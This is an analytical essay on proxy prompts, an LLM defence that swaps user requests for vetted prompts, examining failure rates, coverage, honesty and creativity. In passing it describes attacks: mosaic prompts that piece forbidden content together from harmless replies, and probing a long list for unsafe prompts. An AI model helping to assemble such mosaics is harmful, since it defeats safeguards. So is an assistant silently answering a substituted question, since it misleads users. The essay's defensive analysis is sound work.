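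Another objection is that harmless replies can add up to something harmful. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. A user who knows how something forbidden breaks down into innocent parts can ask for each part in a separate conversation and then combine them. Checking each request or reply on its own will not detect this. Glukhov and colleagues point out that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his laws of robotics, in which several robots each do something that looks innocent and together poison a person.

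With proxy prompts, the user can collect only the parts that the list offers. Combining all the replies of a recipe assistant just gives the user a collection of recipes. Combined replies from an assistant for programmers or chemists could be more dangerous, and the developer can't check every combination, since 1,000 prompts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. But the attack requires a user who already knows how the parts fit together. The paper's example is a model that may write single letters, which can in a sense produce any text, but only for someone who already knows the text. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers have to judge the risk case by case. This isn't a jailbreak in the sense of the first premise, since the model never produces anything forbidden, but it should concern developers who worry about what users can do with the replies.

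### Bad replies to vetted prompts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that passes every test can still get a bad reply later.

Basic statistics shows how much a clean test proves. If a prompt gets a bad reply with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no bad reply in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

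(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a prompt produces no failures in 300 samples, the developer can be fairly confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time, which isn't very reassuring for an assistant with many users. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 samples per prompt without a failure, or 30 million for a list of 1,000 prompts.

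This bound applies to each prompt separately. If all 1,000 prompts had a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, around 50 would pass the test by luck. To be 95% confident about the whole list at once, the developer would need about 99,000 samples per prompt, or 99 million in total.

Somebody also has to judge the replies. At 20 seconds each, 30 million replies would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work. A developer would have to use software, and software that judges replies by their meaning is a filter, with the weaknesses of filters. Filtering is easier here than usual, though, because no attacker has influenced the replies.

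A developer who cares only about the average failure rate needs much less testing. If the test uses each prompt as often as real users trigger it, 30,000 clean replies are enough to bound the whole assistant's failure rate at 1 in 10,000. But someone who wants a bad reply can pick the worst prompt on the list and send it repeatedly, and a prompt that fails once in 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 10,000 attempts. The developer could limit how often a user can repeat a request.

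Storing the replies is more thorough. A developer could generate 20 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, have people read all 20,000, and give each user a random one of the 20 replies to their prompt. This extends the lookup table from one entry per prompt to 20. At 20 seconds per reply, the reading would take about 111 hours, or roughly three weeks for one person. Users would still get some variety, and someone would have read every reply before a user saw it.

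These bad replies don't depend on how the user words the request, so none of this refutes the first premise as stated. A careful user and a malicious one who trigger the same prompt are equally likely to get a bad reply.

### Harm without a jailbreak

Proxy prompts can improve security while making safety worse. Security here means limiting what an attacker can achieve, and safety means keeping people from harm, including people who aren't attacking anything.

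Suppose somebody tells a cooking assistant that they haven't eaten for days and no longer want to be alive. Most of the approved prompts are about food, and the message mentions eating, so the software matches it to "Suggest something to cook for dinner". The model receives only that prompt and replies with a cheerful recipe for pasta. Although nobody has jailbroken the assistant and the prompt was safe, the reply ignores a person in crisis who asked for help, and may well harm them.

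The example is invented, but it shows a gap in exhaustive vetting. The developer can check every approved prompt with its reply and find nothing wrong, because the recipe is harmful only in relation to a message that isn't on the list. With open input, the model would have received that message and might have responded with concern and a helpline number.

A higher threshold helps only if the fallback is suitable, and a list of the assistant's cooking skills doesn't help someone in crisis. A better remedy is a separate check of every message for signs of crisis, which triggers a fixed reply saying where to get help. This check will sometimes fail because it is a filter that judges meaning. However, the theoretical results about filters concern worst cases and attackers who try to get past them, and a person in distress usually isn't trying to get past the check. The developer can also make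 the check very sensitive, since an unnecessary helpline number barely inconveniences other users.

### Substituting a request without telling the user

*API to Prevent Prompt Injection & Jailbreaks* suggests swapping dynamite for a birthday cake and remarks that the "LLM will know no different". It doesn't mention telling the user, which raises a question about honesty.

If deceiving someone means deliberately giving them a false belief, answering a question about dynamite with a cake recipe is hardly deception. The user can see that something has happened to the request. They may think the assistant is broken or making fun of them, but they are unlikely to believe that the recipe is for dynamite.

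The risk of a false belief is greatest when the approved prompt closely matches the request. If a user asks about the calories in a particular brand of bread and the software substitutes a question about bread in general, the user gets a plausible number and has no reason to doubt it. Someone with diabetes might act on the wrong number. People normally take a reply as an answer to the question they asked, and the developer knows this. Even if the developer doesn't intend to mislead anyone, a system that relies on users not noticing the substitution comes close to deception.

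Keeping quiet about how a defence works can make a filter more secure, since an attacker can use each refusal to improve the next attempt. Secrecy helps proxy prompts much less, because knowing the list doesn't help an attacker get any text past it. Glukhov and colleagues recommend being open about such defences in general. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works. Proxy prompts can meet this standard better than most defences.

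The simplest solution is to show users which question the assistant is answering, for example with the line "Calories in bread (general)" above the reply. If the approved prompt contains business rules that the developer wants to keep private, the developer can show a short label instead. Seeing the question also lets users notice a false match and try again. When nothing on the list fits, saying that the assistant can't help is more honest than answering a different question.

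### The guarantee that survives

Despite these objections, approved prompts can still provide a real guarantee, though a narrower one than "100% safe". It holds only if the software replaces requests correctly and the model receives one approved prompt at a time, with no chat history, no free text in slots and no documents that the developer hasn't vetted.

Let *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ be all the prompts that the software can send, including every filled-in version of a prompt with slots and any prompt that it uses as a fallback, and let *F*(*q*) be the probability that the model gives a forbidden reply to *q*. For a user's request *p*, the software sends *T*(*p*), which is always one of these prompts. So for every possible request,

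*F*(*T*(*p*)) ≤ max(*F*(*q*₁), …, *F*(*q*ₙ)).

A single user request, however cleverly worded, is never more likely to produce a forbidden reply than the riskiest prompt on the developer's approved list.

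## How many requests a list of approved prompts can cover

The third premise of the forum's argument is that a fixed list of approved prompts leaves out much of what people would ask. How much it leaves out depends on the assistant. Customers mostly ask a bank's assistant for the same few dozen things, but people ask a general assistant about nearly anything, and often paste in their own text.

### Coverage and the two errors

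The coverage *C* of a list of approved prompts is the share of legitimate requests an assistant receives that at least one prompt on the list serves properly. A request is legitimate if the developer has no reason to forbid it. A prompt serves a request properly if a good answer to the prompt would also be a good answer to the request, since the user gets only the answer to the prompt.

Every legitimate request then ends in one of three ways. The software sends a prompt that serves it (a correct match), sends a prompt that doesn't (a false match), or finds no score above the threshold and turns the user away (a false block). If *m*, *f* and *b* are the shares of these outcomes, then

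*m* + *f* + *b* = 1 and *m* ≤ *C*, so *f* + *b* ≥ 1 − *C*.

If a list covers 60 per cent of requests, at least 40 per cent will be wrongly blocked or matched to the wrong prompt, however good the matching is. Raising the threshold for a match blocks some requests that would otherwise get the wrong prompt, but it also blocks some that would have got the right one, because people sometimes word a request so unusually that even the right prompt gets a low score. Lowering the threshold does the reverse.

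*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) proves a related bound. If the list covers a share *C* of requests and the software matches a share *h*, at least 1 − *C*/*h* of the matches are false. For example, if the list covers 60 per cent of requests but the developer sets the threshold so low that the software matches 80 per cent, at least a quarter of the matches will be false.

In *TweakLLM*, Cheema, Aamir and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between avoiding wrong matches and finding real duplicates. They used pairs of similar questions from the website Quora, which people had labelled as duplicates or not, storing one question from each pair and looking up the other. At a similarity threshold of 0.70, about 10 per cent of the matches were wrong. At 0.97, only 3 per cent were wrong, but the software found just a fifth of the real duplicates. Quora's pairs are unusually similar,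 so ordinary requests would probably give worse results.

### How coverage grows with the list

A simple model gives a rough idea of how quickly coverage grows as the developer adds prompts. Suppose there are *M* types of request, each of which needs its own approved prompt, and suppose their frequencies follow Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word counts. The *k*-th most common type then has a share of the traffic proportional to 1/*k*, and a list of the *N* most common types covers

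*C* = H(*N*) / H(*M*), where H(*n*) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

The table compares a narrow domain of 2,000 types with a broad one of a million. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from real traffic.

| Approved prompts | Coverage with 2,000 types | Coverage with 1,000,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 100% (2,000 are enough) | 68% |
| 100,000 | 100% (2,000 are enough) | 84% |

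In the broad domain, the first 1,000 prompts cover 52 per cent of requests. Each tenfold increase in prompts adds 16 percentage points, so 90 per cent coverage takes about 237,000 prompts. The share of requests lost therefore depends mainly on how broad the domain is. With 1,000 prompts, a developer loses 8 per cent of requests in the narrower domain and 48 per cent in the broad one.

The model's weak point is the idea of a type. If questions about French toast and porridge need different answers, they are different types, so *M* grows with every distinction that matters to users. Real frequencies may also fall off faster or more slowly than 1/*k*. The model assumes perfect matching, so it gives only the highest possible share of correct matches.

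### Sorting requests into known categories

Dialogue system researchers have studied the matching step for years, and they call it intent detection. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, a set of 22,500 short requests covering 150 intents, such as transferring money or asking whether food has gone off. The dataset also includes 1,200 requests that fit none of the intents, such as "how are my sports teams doing".

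Larson and colleagues' best classifier put about 97 per cent of the ordinary requests under the right intent. With a threshold, it recognised only 52 per cent of the out-of-scope requests and assigned the rest to intents that didn't fit. Extra training examples raised the best result of any system to 66 per cent. Larson and colleagues consider assigning an out-of-scope request to an intent the more serious kind of error, because the user gets a completely wrong response, whereas a fallback at least lets the user try again.

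Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, repeated the exercise with newer systems, including RoBERTa and Claude Haiku. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on CLINC150's examples. They gave Claude Haiku, a general model, only the names of the intents and the option to answer that none applied. RoBERTa chose the right intent for 96.0 per cent of the in-scope requests and Claude Haiku for 89.2 per cent. But Claude Haiku recognised 85.6 per cent of the out-of-scope requests, and RoBERTa only 58.1 per cent.

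These and the other published scores can be used to work out what happened to all 5,500 test requests. The 1,000 out-of-scope requests count as legitimate here, since there is nothing wrong with asking about sports teams. The list therefore covers 4,500 of the 5,500 legitimate requests, or 81.8 per cent.

| Matcher | Correct match | False match | False block |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on examples | 78.5% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
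| Claude Haiku, given only the intent names | 73.0% | 8.6% | 18.4% |
| A perfect matcher | 81.8% | 0% | 18.2% |

Claude Haiku made fewer false matches mainly by rejecting more requests, much as a higher threshold would. Which system is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how many real requests fall outside the list. CLINC150's designers chose to put 18 per cent of the test requests outside the list, so that figure doesn't estimate how often real users make such requests.

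Rodrigues and Vas also tested a system closer to the forum's method than either of these. It embedded each request and picked the intent of the most similar stored examples. It got 75.1 per cent of the 5,500 requests right with all the training examples and 64.2 per cent with five per intent, compared with about 89 per cent for both RoBERTa and Claude Haiku. A developer who stores a handful of sample requests with each approved prompt should probably expect accuracy near 64 per cent, although some of the errors come from out-of-scope requests, which are hard for all systems.

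A narrow domain doesn't guarantee easy matching either. On ATIS, a collection of questions about flights with 26 intents, the five-example version got only 28.1 per cent right. Some ATIS intents combine others, such as flights together with fares, and this overlap probably makes the nearest example a poor guide. BANKING77, another standard test, has 77 intents, all from banking, according to *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026). With only 77 intents, a bank could probably write its approved prompts in a few days, but the software would then have to tell very similar ones apart.

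### Evidence from semantic caches

A semantic cache stores a model's answers and reuses one when a new request is close enough in meaning to an old one. Companies use these caches to save money and time, but users risk getting a good answer to a question they didn't ask, as they do with proxy prompts.

Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, tested a cache on the opening messages of real chatbot conversations. The cache held 10,000 earlier messages and matched 51 to 57 per cent of the new ones, depending on the rule for which messages to keep. They then had a language model judge, for a sample of the matches, whether a correct and complete answer to the old message would also be one to the new message. Only 3 to 4 per cent passed, so the cache could properly serve about 2 per cent of requests. By comparison, a list of 10,000 prompts covers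 68 per cent of requests in the Zipf illustration.

The comparison is unfair to approved prompts in several ways. The cache held whatever people had asked, while a developer would choose common requests and word the prompts broadly. The researchers had removed exact repeats, which are the easiest requests to serve. Their threshold was only 0.55, and the judge was a small model with strict instructions and no human check. Still, a higher threshold would have helped less than one might expect, because the judge accepted just 8.9 per cent of even the closest tenth of the matches, which had a typical similarity of 0.95. Many of these messages shared a long template and differed only in the text that people had inserted, which a proxy prompt would drop.

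Kulkarni and colleagues also found that thresholds don't carry over between embedding models. When they switched to a model that gives even unrelated messages a similarity of around 0.7, every request counted as a match under the same threshold. A developer who changes the embedding model but keeps the old threshold could end up with an assistant that never uses its fallback and is often wrong. One threshold may not suit every request to the same assistant either. *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends a higher threshold when users request code than when they request ordinary text.

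A better approach is to decide first how many wrong answers are acceptable. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) set a limit on wrong answers as a share of all requests and designed a cache that adjusts itself to stay below it. With a limit of 1 per cent, the cache answered 25.5 per cent of chat prompts and 6.9 per cent of web searches with stored answers. The chat prompts included machine-written paraphrases, so they repeated more than real ones would. When a stricter language model judged the matches, the share of chat prompts answered this way fell to 4.8 per cent, and roughly one in seven of the reused answers was wrong. Caches with a fixed threshold did worse, and even at 0.99 one exceeded the limit in 5 of 15 tests, once by a factor of five.

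About 30 per cent of the web searches in that study had no paraphrase elsewhere in the data. A developer could in principle have written an approved prompt for each, but it's hard to see why anyone would do so for a question that one person asks once.

Loose matches can be more useful if a model adapts the stored answer to the new request. Cheema and colleagues had a small language model do this, and people in a survey, mostly students, found the results about as satisfactory as fresh answers from a much larger model. But the small model has to read the new request, so adding this step to a proxy-prompt system lets the user's own words reach a model again.

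### What people ask general assistants

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million messages from private users into 24 categories. These categories are very broad, so their small number doesn't show that a short list of approved prompts could cover most of ChatGPT's traffic. For example, one category is "Edit or Critique Provided Text", and an approved prompt with only those words would be useless without the text to edit.

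Such requests are common. By mid-2025, writing made up about 24 per cent of ChatGPT messages, and over the whole study about two-thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to change, translate or summarise something the user had supplied. These figures suggest that around 16 per cent of all messages contained text that no approved prompt could replace. Strict proxy prompts would therefore cover at most about 84 per cent of messages, however long the list was.

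Practical guidance was the largest group, at about 29 per cent. Chatterji and colleagues distinguish it from seeking information by how much the answer depends on the user. A list could include a question about the Boston Marathon's qualifying times, which are the same for everyone of a given age and gender, but a training plan has to fit one runner's goals and fitness. Seeking information, the group that suits approved prompts best, made up about 24 per cent, but many of its messages make sense only in context. In one of the study's invented examples, a user asks for cultural activities to do with teenagers and then types "10 more".

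Fiction made up only 1.4 per cent of messages, so most of what a list would leave out isn't creative writing in the usual sense. The share is much higher in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their data. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) reports that 10.8 per cent of the prompts that researchers classified in a later, larger version asked for stories. In *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues found the prompts in the earlier version more diverse than those in the other collections they examined.

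The figure for ordinary users is probably closer to OpenAI's. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that WildChat required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to test the model's limits, and that heavy users dominate it. Sexual or otherwise explicit content also appeared in 43.5 per cent of the story prompts. For a developer who forbids such content, legitimate story requests would make up only about 6 per cent of all prompts.

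Anthropic's reports on its assistant Claude give another measure of variety by sorting conversations according to the tasks in O*NET, an American survey of what people do in their jobs. In November 2025 the ten most common tasks made up 24 per cent of use on Claude.ai and 32 per cent of traffic from business customers who build Claude into their own software. By February 2026, according to The Decoder, the figure for Claude.ai had fallen to 19 per cent. Anthropic (2026) attributes part of the fall to programming work that moved to another of its products.

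In the Zipf illustration, the top ten types get 20 per cent of the traffic when there are a million types, and 36 per cent when there are 2,000. The figures for Claude.ai and for businesses are fairly close to these values, but that may well be a coincidence. A single O*NET task covers a great many different requests, so serving them all could require far more than a million approved prompts.

### A million approved prompts

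One reply is that a language model could write millions of approved prompts and another model could check them, so nobody would have to write the list by hand. In the illustration, a million prompts would cover the whole broad domain.

Reading 20 replies to each of a million prompts would take one person more than 50 years of full-time work. A model could do it for far less. Rodrigues and Vas put the price of Claude Haiku at $0.25 per 1,000 requests, so judging all 20 million replies would cost $5,000. Judging 30,000 replies per prompt, enough to bound each prompt's failure rate at about 1 in 10,000, would cost $7.5 million. The real costs would be higher, because replies are longer than the requests in that study and the developer also has to generate them, but almost any company could still afford the smaller check.

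The guarantee is weaker, however, because approval now depends on a fallible program. The bound on forbidden replies is set by the riskiest prompt on the list, and that prompt is likely to be riskier when the list is longer. Suppose one generated prompt in 1,000 is unsafe and the checking model catches 99 per cent of these. Ten unsafe prompts then remain among the million, and nobody knows which they are. An attacker can look for them by sending requests close to a forbidden subject. This is still better than open input, since the attacker can't add unsafe prompts to the list and the developer can delete each one once it is found.

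False matches are harder to deal with. Adding a prompt to the list can never lower a request's best score, so at a fixed threshold more requests have a match, including some that no prompt on the list serves. When Kulkarni and colleagues expanded a cache from 10 to 30 per cent of a large collection of messages, the share of new messages with a match rose from 78 to 88 per cent. They didn't judge the matches in the larger cache, so it isn't clear how many of the additional ones were good.

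A longer list also contains more prompts that nearly fit a request, which makes the right one harder to pick. Cheema and colleagues note that embeddings can confuse questions with opposite meanings, such as why something is good and why it is bad, and a list of a million prompts would contain many such pairs. Rodrigues and Vas provide limited evidence of how quickly errors increase as the list grows. With 75 intents to choose from, Claude Haiku got about 6 per cent of requests wrong. With all 150, it chose the wrong intent for about 7 per cent and wrongly rejected another 3 or 4 per cent. The second test also let it answer that no intent applied, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The increase is modest, but it comes from doubling the list once, and growing it from 150 to a million would take more than 12 doublings.

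A generated list would help most with questions that many people ask in different words, if the matching is good enough. It would not help users who want ChatGPT to correct an email they wrote this morning, because no model can put that email on the list in advance. To serve them, the developer would have to add a free-text slot and give up the guarantee.

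## What creativity means here and which part is lost

The second premise of the forum's argument is that what a model can create depends on what someone asks of it. Whether this is true depends on what creativity means and whose creativity is at stake. The post that introduced proxy prompts, in *How to avoid GPTs give out it's instruction?*, refers to creativity "from the LLM". But users are the most likely to complain, for example when they want a ballad about French toast and get a calorie count.

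### Definitions of creativity

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both new and valuable. Runco and Jaeger (2012), who traced the history of this standard definition, call the two requirements originality and effectiveness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers describe the value in various ways, such as usefulness or appropriateness to the task at hand. If value means appropriateness to the task, it depends on whose task is meant. A ballad about porridge may be a fine response to the approved prompt "Write a ballad about something people eat for breakfast", but it isn't what the user asked for.

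Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, also defines creativity as the ability to produce new and valuable ideas. An idea only has to be new to the person who has it, so someone who thinks up a joke without knowing that others have told it for years is being creative. She distinguishes three kinds of creativity:

- Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when Macbeth describes sleep as knitting up a torn sleeve.
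- Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style, such as a school of painting or a national cuisine, and discovers what its rules allow.
- Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules. If all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene can't be a ring, so Friedrich von Kekulé had to give up that assumption to propose that it is one.

Proxy prompts particularly limit combinations like the French toast ballad, because a developer is unlikely to list one that hardly anybody has thought of. A developer with 100 subjects could perhaps write a prompt for each of the 4,950 pairs, but there are 161,700 groups of three. Requests to change the rules of a form are limited almost as much. If someone asks for a ballad told backwards in which the refrain loses a word each time, the nearest approved prompt is probably "Write a ballad", and the model will keep the rules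 the user wanted to break. Exploration is limited least, since the model can still write many different ballads, though the user can't direct it.

### Variety without a request

A list of approved prompts could reduce three things that the forum's claim doesn't separate. The first is variety, or how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. The second is fit, or how well an answer matches the user's idea. The third is the user's own creative part in the exchange, such as having the idea, directing the model or choosing among its answers.

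Replacing requests reduces variety only a little, because a model can write a great many things in response to a single prompt. Suppose a developer's entire list is "Write a short story", and the developer sets a high temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often. It might write about a lighthouse keeper one time and a stolen tuba the next. Some of the stories could be new and valuable, although they turn into nonsense at very high temperatures. Nothing users type affects the stories. So if the second premise is about variety, it is mostly wrong.

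Much older programs also produced varied work without anyone requesting it. Boden describes JAPE, which made punning riddles by combining a network of more than 30,000 words and concepts with fixed patterns such as "What do you get when you cross x with y?" She judged its jokes good enough for a Christmas cracker. AARON, a program that made coloured drawings, used colour schemes that its programmer admitted he wouldn't have had the courage to use.

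Variety does suffer if the developer stores a few checked replies to each prompt and never lets the model write new ones.

### The limit on fit

Suppose a user asks for a poem to read at the funeral of their grandfather Anton, who ran a ferry and never learned to swim. The software instead sends the pre-approved prompt "Write a poem about a grandparent", and the model writes a moving poem about a grandmother's garden. This poem may well be creative by the standard definition, but the user can't read it at the funeral because it isn't about Anton.

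The user could keep asking until a poem included the right details, but this could take a very long time. In an invented example, if one in 500 of the model's grandparent poems includes a ferry, and one in 500 of those calls the ferryman Anton, the user would have to read about 250,000 poems on average to find one with both details. Getting many different poems is therefore a poor substitute for getting one that fits the user's request.

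Information theory puts a limit on the fit. Let *R* be the user's request, *K* the approved prompt that the software sends, and *A* the model's answer, and let *N* be the number of approved prompts, counting the fallback as one of them. The model sees *K* but not *R*, so two requests that lead to the same *K* have the same chance of getting any particular answer. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, *A* then can't contain more information about *R* than *K* does. So

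I(*R*; *A*) ≤ I(*R*; *K*) ≤ H(*K*) ≤ log₂ *N*.

The mutual information I(*R*; *A*) is how many bits someone learns about the request, on average, by reading the answer. The entropy H(*K*) is the average number of bits needed to record which prompt the software chose. The limit of about 10 bits for 1,000 prompts therefore applies to the answer too, however long it is. The answer can reach this limit only if users trigger all the prompts equally often. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law, as in the illustration of coverage, the limit is about 7.5 bits.

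A short message contains much more information. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon estimated how much by having a person guess passages from a book letter by letter. The more often the guesses are right, the less information each letter adds. When the person knew the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From such results, he calculated that a letter of literary English adds between 0.6 and 1.3 bits when about 100 letters come before it.

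Later work mostly lowers the upper end of this range. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) cites an upper limit of 1.25 bits, which Cover and King obtained in 1978 by having people gamble on the next letter. Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* puts the true value at 1.1 bits or less.

At Shannon's rates, a message of 100 characters contains 60 to 130 bits. This range is probably a little low for a message that stands alone, because the opening letters are harder to guess. Shannon's figures for the first 15 letters add up to about 23 to 37 bits.

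| Source of information | Bits |
|---|---|
| A choice from 50 approved prompts | at most 5.6 |
| A choice from 1,000 approved prompts | at most 10.0 |
| A choice from 1,000,000 approved prompts | at most 19.9 |
| The first 15 letters of a message | about 23 to 37 |
| A message of 100 characters | about 60 to 130 |

To match even the lower figure for a 100-character message, a developer would need 2⁶⁰ approved prompts, or more than a billion billion.

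This comparison exaggerates the loss, because users don't care about all the information in their messages. "How fattening is French toast?" and "Calories in French toast, please" differ by many bits, but the same answer serves both. Only the bits that would change a good answer matter. For a common factual question, there may be few enough of these for an approved prompt to carry. For the poem, the name and the ferry alone come to about 18 bits on the invented numbers above, and the user presumably remembers more about Anton.

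A user could convey more by making several choices. At 10 bits per choice, conveying as much information as a 100-character message would take at least 6 to 13 choices. But the list would need prompts such as "Set it on a river", and the model would also have to see the earlier choices, so the developer would lose the strict guarantee.

### The same limit for attackers and writers

The inequality holds for every user. The model never receives an instruction that an attacker hides in a request, just as it never receives the writer's detail about the ferry. The forum's contributors were right about a trade-off to the extent that a developer who lets more of the writers' own details through also gives attackers more room.

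Limiting the user's choice to a few bits doesn't make a system safe. If a list has two prompts, one asking for a birthday cake recipe and the other for instructions for making dynamite, the choice carries at most one bit, which is enough to get the dynamite instructions. By contrast, a slot that accepts any of 500 dish names can add about 9 bits without any obvious danger. The security of proxy prompts comes from the vetting, and a short list helps mainly because there is less to vet.

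This suggests that a developer can sometimes improve the fit at little risk by choosing which bits to let through. An assistant for funeral poems could offer menus of relatives, occupations and places, with names from a long approved list. The poem about Anton could then probably mention his ferry, but perhaps not that he couldn't swim.

### The user's own part

An assistant might offer 50 good story openings and let the user pick one, a choice that carries at most 5.6 bits of information. If the model then writes the rest of the story, the user has contributed very little, but if the user writes the rest alone, the story is nearly all theirs. The software receives the same information in both cases, so the limit on information doesn't determine how creative the user can be.

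Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a measure of how much of a text comes from the person who prompted the model. If *x* is the person's input and *y* the finished text, the contribution is

φ = (I(*y*) − I(*y* | *x*)) / I(*y*),

where I(*y*) is how surprising the text is to the model without the input, and I(*y* | *x*) how surprising it is with the input. If the input makes the text almost completely predictable, φ is close to 1.

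They tested the measure on poems, news articles, and abstracts of papers and patents. Scores were highest when models polished a complete text written by a person, lower when they wrote from a summary, and lower still when they had only a title. In about 96 per cent of 1,500 pairs of texts, the measure agreed with human judges on which text owed more to a person, though the researchers had left out pairs with similar scores. In two examples from real chatbot conversations, an editing request scored 93 per cent and a creative writing request 16 per cent.

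With proxy prompts, the score would need careful interpretation, because the developer wrote the input and the user only chose it. A poem of 1,000 characters contains 600 to 1,300 bits at Shannon's rates, so a choice from 1,000 prompts would account for at most about 1 or 2 per cent of that information. This is a rough estimate, because model-written text is probably more predictable than the book Shannon used.

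Xie and colleagues warn against equating this kind of contribution with creativity, because selecting and arranging a model's output can be a significant creative contribution. Someone who reads 200 poems generated from an approved prompt and makes a good anthology of 12 has done something creative, even though they wrote none of the words the model received.

Still, people may feel that less of the result is theirs. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a study with 176 participants, concludes that AI help can save effort with little harm to the text but weaken the writer's sense of owning it. In the experiments in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), techniques that got people to write longer prompts strengthened that sense but took more effort. Choosing from a list takes hardly any effort, so it would presumably do little for ownership.

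The clearest evidence that output can be varied even when the user contributes less comes from image generators. *The role of interface design on prompt-mediated creativity in Generative AI* (Torricelli, Martino and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 145,000 prompts from two of them. Stable Diffusion users had to write a prompt for each new picture. Pick-a-Pic users could also click to get another picture from the same prompt, and those pictures varied more than Stable Diffusion's repeats did.

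Pick-a-Pic offered more variety per prompt than Stable Diffusion, but its users explored less. Among users with similar levels of activity, the average Pick-a-Pic user wrote only 8.7 different prompts, against 58.0 for Stable Diffusion. Pick-a-Pic prompts were also shorter and didn't grow longer with practice as Stable Diffusion prompts did. Most Stable Diffusion users changed topic in more than half of their prompts, while nearly all Pick-a-Pic users did so in fewer than one in five.

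The difference may have other causes. Pick-a-Pic also asked people to rate pictures, so its users may have had different aims, and Torricelli and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control for such factors. Both systems let people type whatever they liked. Still, the study suggests that when users can click instead of writing, many stop developing their own ideas.

An assistant can also encourage users to do more of the creative work. In an experiment reported in *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants refined an initial idea with a model's help. Their ideas became more alike when the model led the process, slightly more alike when it made suggestions, and more diverse when it asked questions. An approved prompt could be "Ask three questions that would help someone improve a story idea", and the user could answer the questions on paper. General questions would probably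 help less than questions about the user's own story, but the user would still do the creative work, and none of their text would reach the model.

### Constraints that help and substitutions that don't

Constraints often make people more creative, so a short list of approved prompts might help. Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg (2019), in *Creativity and Innovation under Constraints*, reviewed 145 studies from leading business journals. They divide constraints into limits on inputs such as time and money, rules about the process, and requirements for the output. They conclude that moderate constraints of all three kinds are better for creativity than either none or very strict ones.

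Approved prompts are most like output constraints. When people can produce anything, they tend to settle for the most obvious solution, because remembering something familiar is easier than finding something new. A constraint that rules out the obvious solution makes them look elsewhere. In Moreau and Dahl's 2005 study of product design, such constraints made people less likely to suggest only the most obvious designs. A very strict constraint has the opposite effect, because it leaves people with too few elements to combine.

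The evidence for an inverted U is weaker for output constraints than for the others. It comes from qualitative case studies of an engineering design process and of research and development teams, and Acar and colleagues say there is little evidence on how these constraints work. An inverted U also fits almost any result, because a constraint that helped can be called moderate and one that did harm can be called too strict. Without knowing where the peak is, a developer can't tell whether 50 or 5,000 approved prompts would be better for creativity.

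A more basic difficulty in applying this research to proxy prompts is that it mostly concerns constraints people know about while they work. A poet writing a sonnet knows it must have fourteen lines and looks for ideas that fit. A user who doesn't know about the list of approved prompts writes whatever comes to mind, and the software then replaces it. The list doesn't make the user look further for an idea, so it lacks the main benefit of an output constraint.

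The user may also resent the replacement. According to Acar and colleagues, people respond better to a constraint they see as a creative challenge than to one they see as an attempt to control them. A constraint that feels controlling starts to do harm at a lower level of strictness. Someone who finds out that an assistant has been secretly replacing their requests is unlikely to see it as a creative challenge.

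An approved prompt still leaves the model room to be creative, and a developer can write the prompt to make its answers less conventional. *IDEAFix* (2026) introduces 25 prompts for this purpose, most of them based on established creativity methods and all reviewed by experts. In one of the strategies designed specifically for language models, the model generates ideas, sorts them into categories, and then has to find new ideas outside those categories. Putting prompts like these on an approved list might well make the model's answers more novel, but it wouldn't restore the ideas that users contribute when they write their own requests.

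The research on constraints applies better if the developer shows users the list. Users could then treat the approved prompts as writing exercises and look for unexpected ways to use them. Someone who wants a piece in which French toast confesses to a crime could ask for a ballad about breakfast and, separately, a murderer's confession, then splice the two together. This is combinational creativity by the user, but it uses the same method as the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues warn about, in which an attacker assembles something forbidden from permitted parts.

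### Preset prompts for beginners

Novices are most likely to benefit from preset prompts, because writing freely to a model doesn't guarantee good ideas. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), novice designers looked for inspiration with an AI image generator, with an ordinary image search or without any support. Those with the image generator stuck more closely to an example they had seen, and had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than the others. The study suggests the fixation may begin with the prompts, since the example can influence what people ask for. An approved prompt written by someone who hadn't seen the example would avoid that problem.

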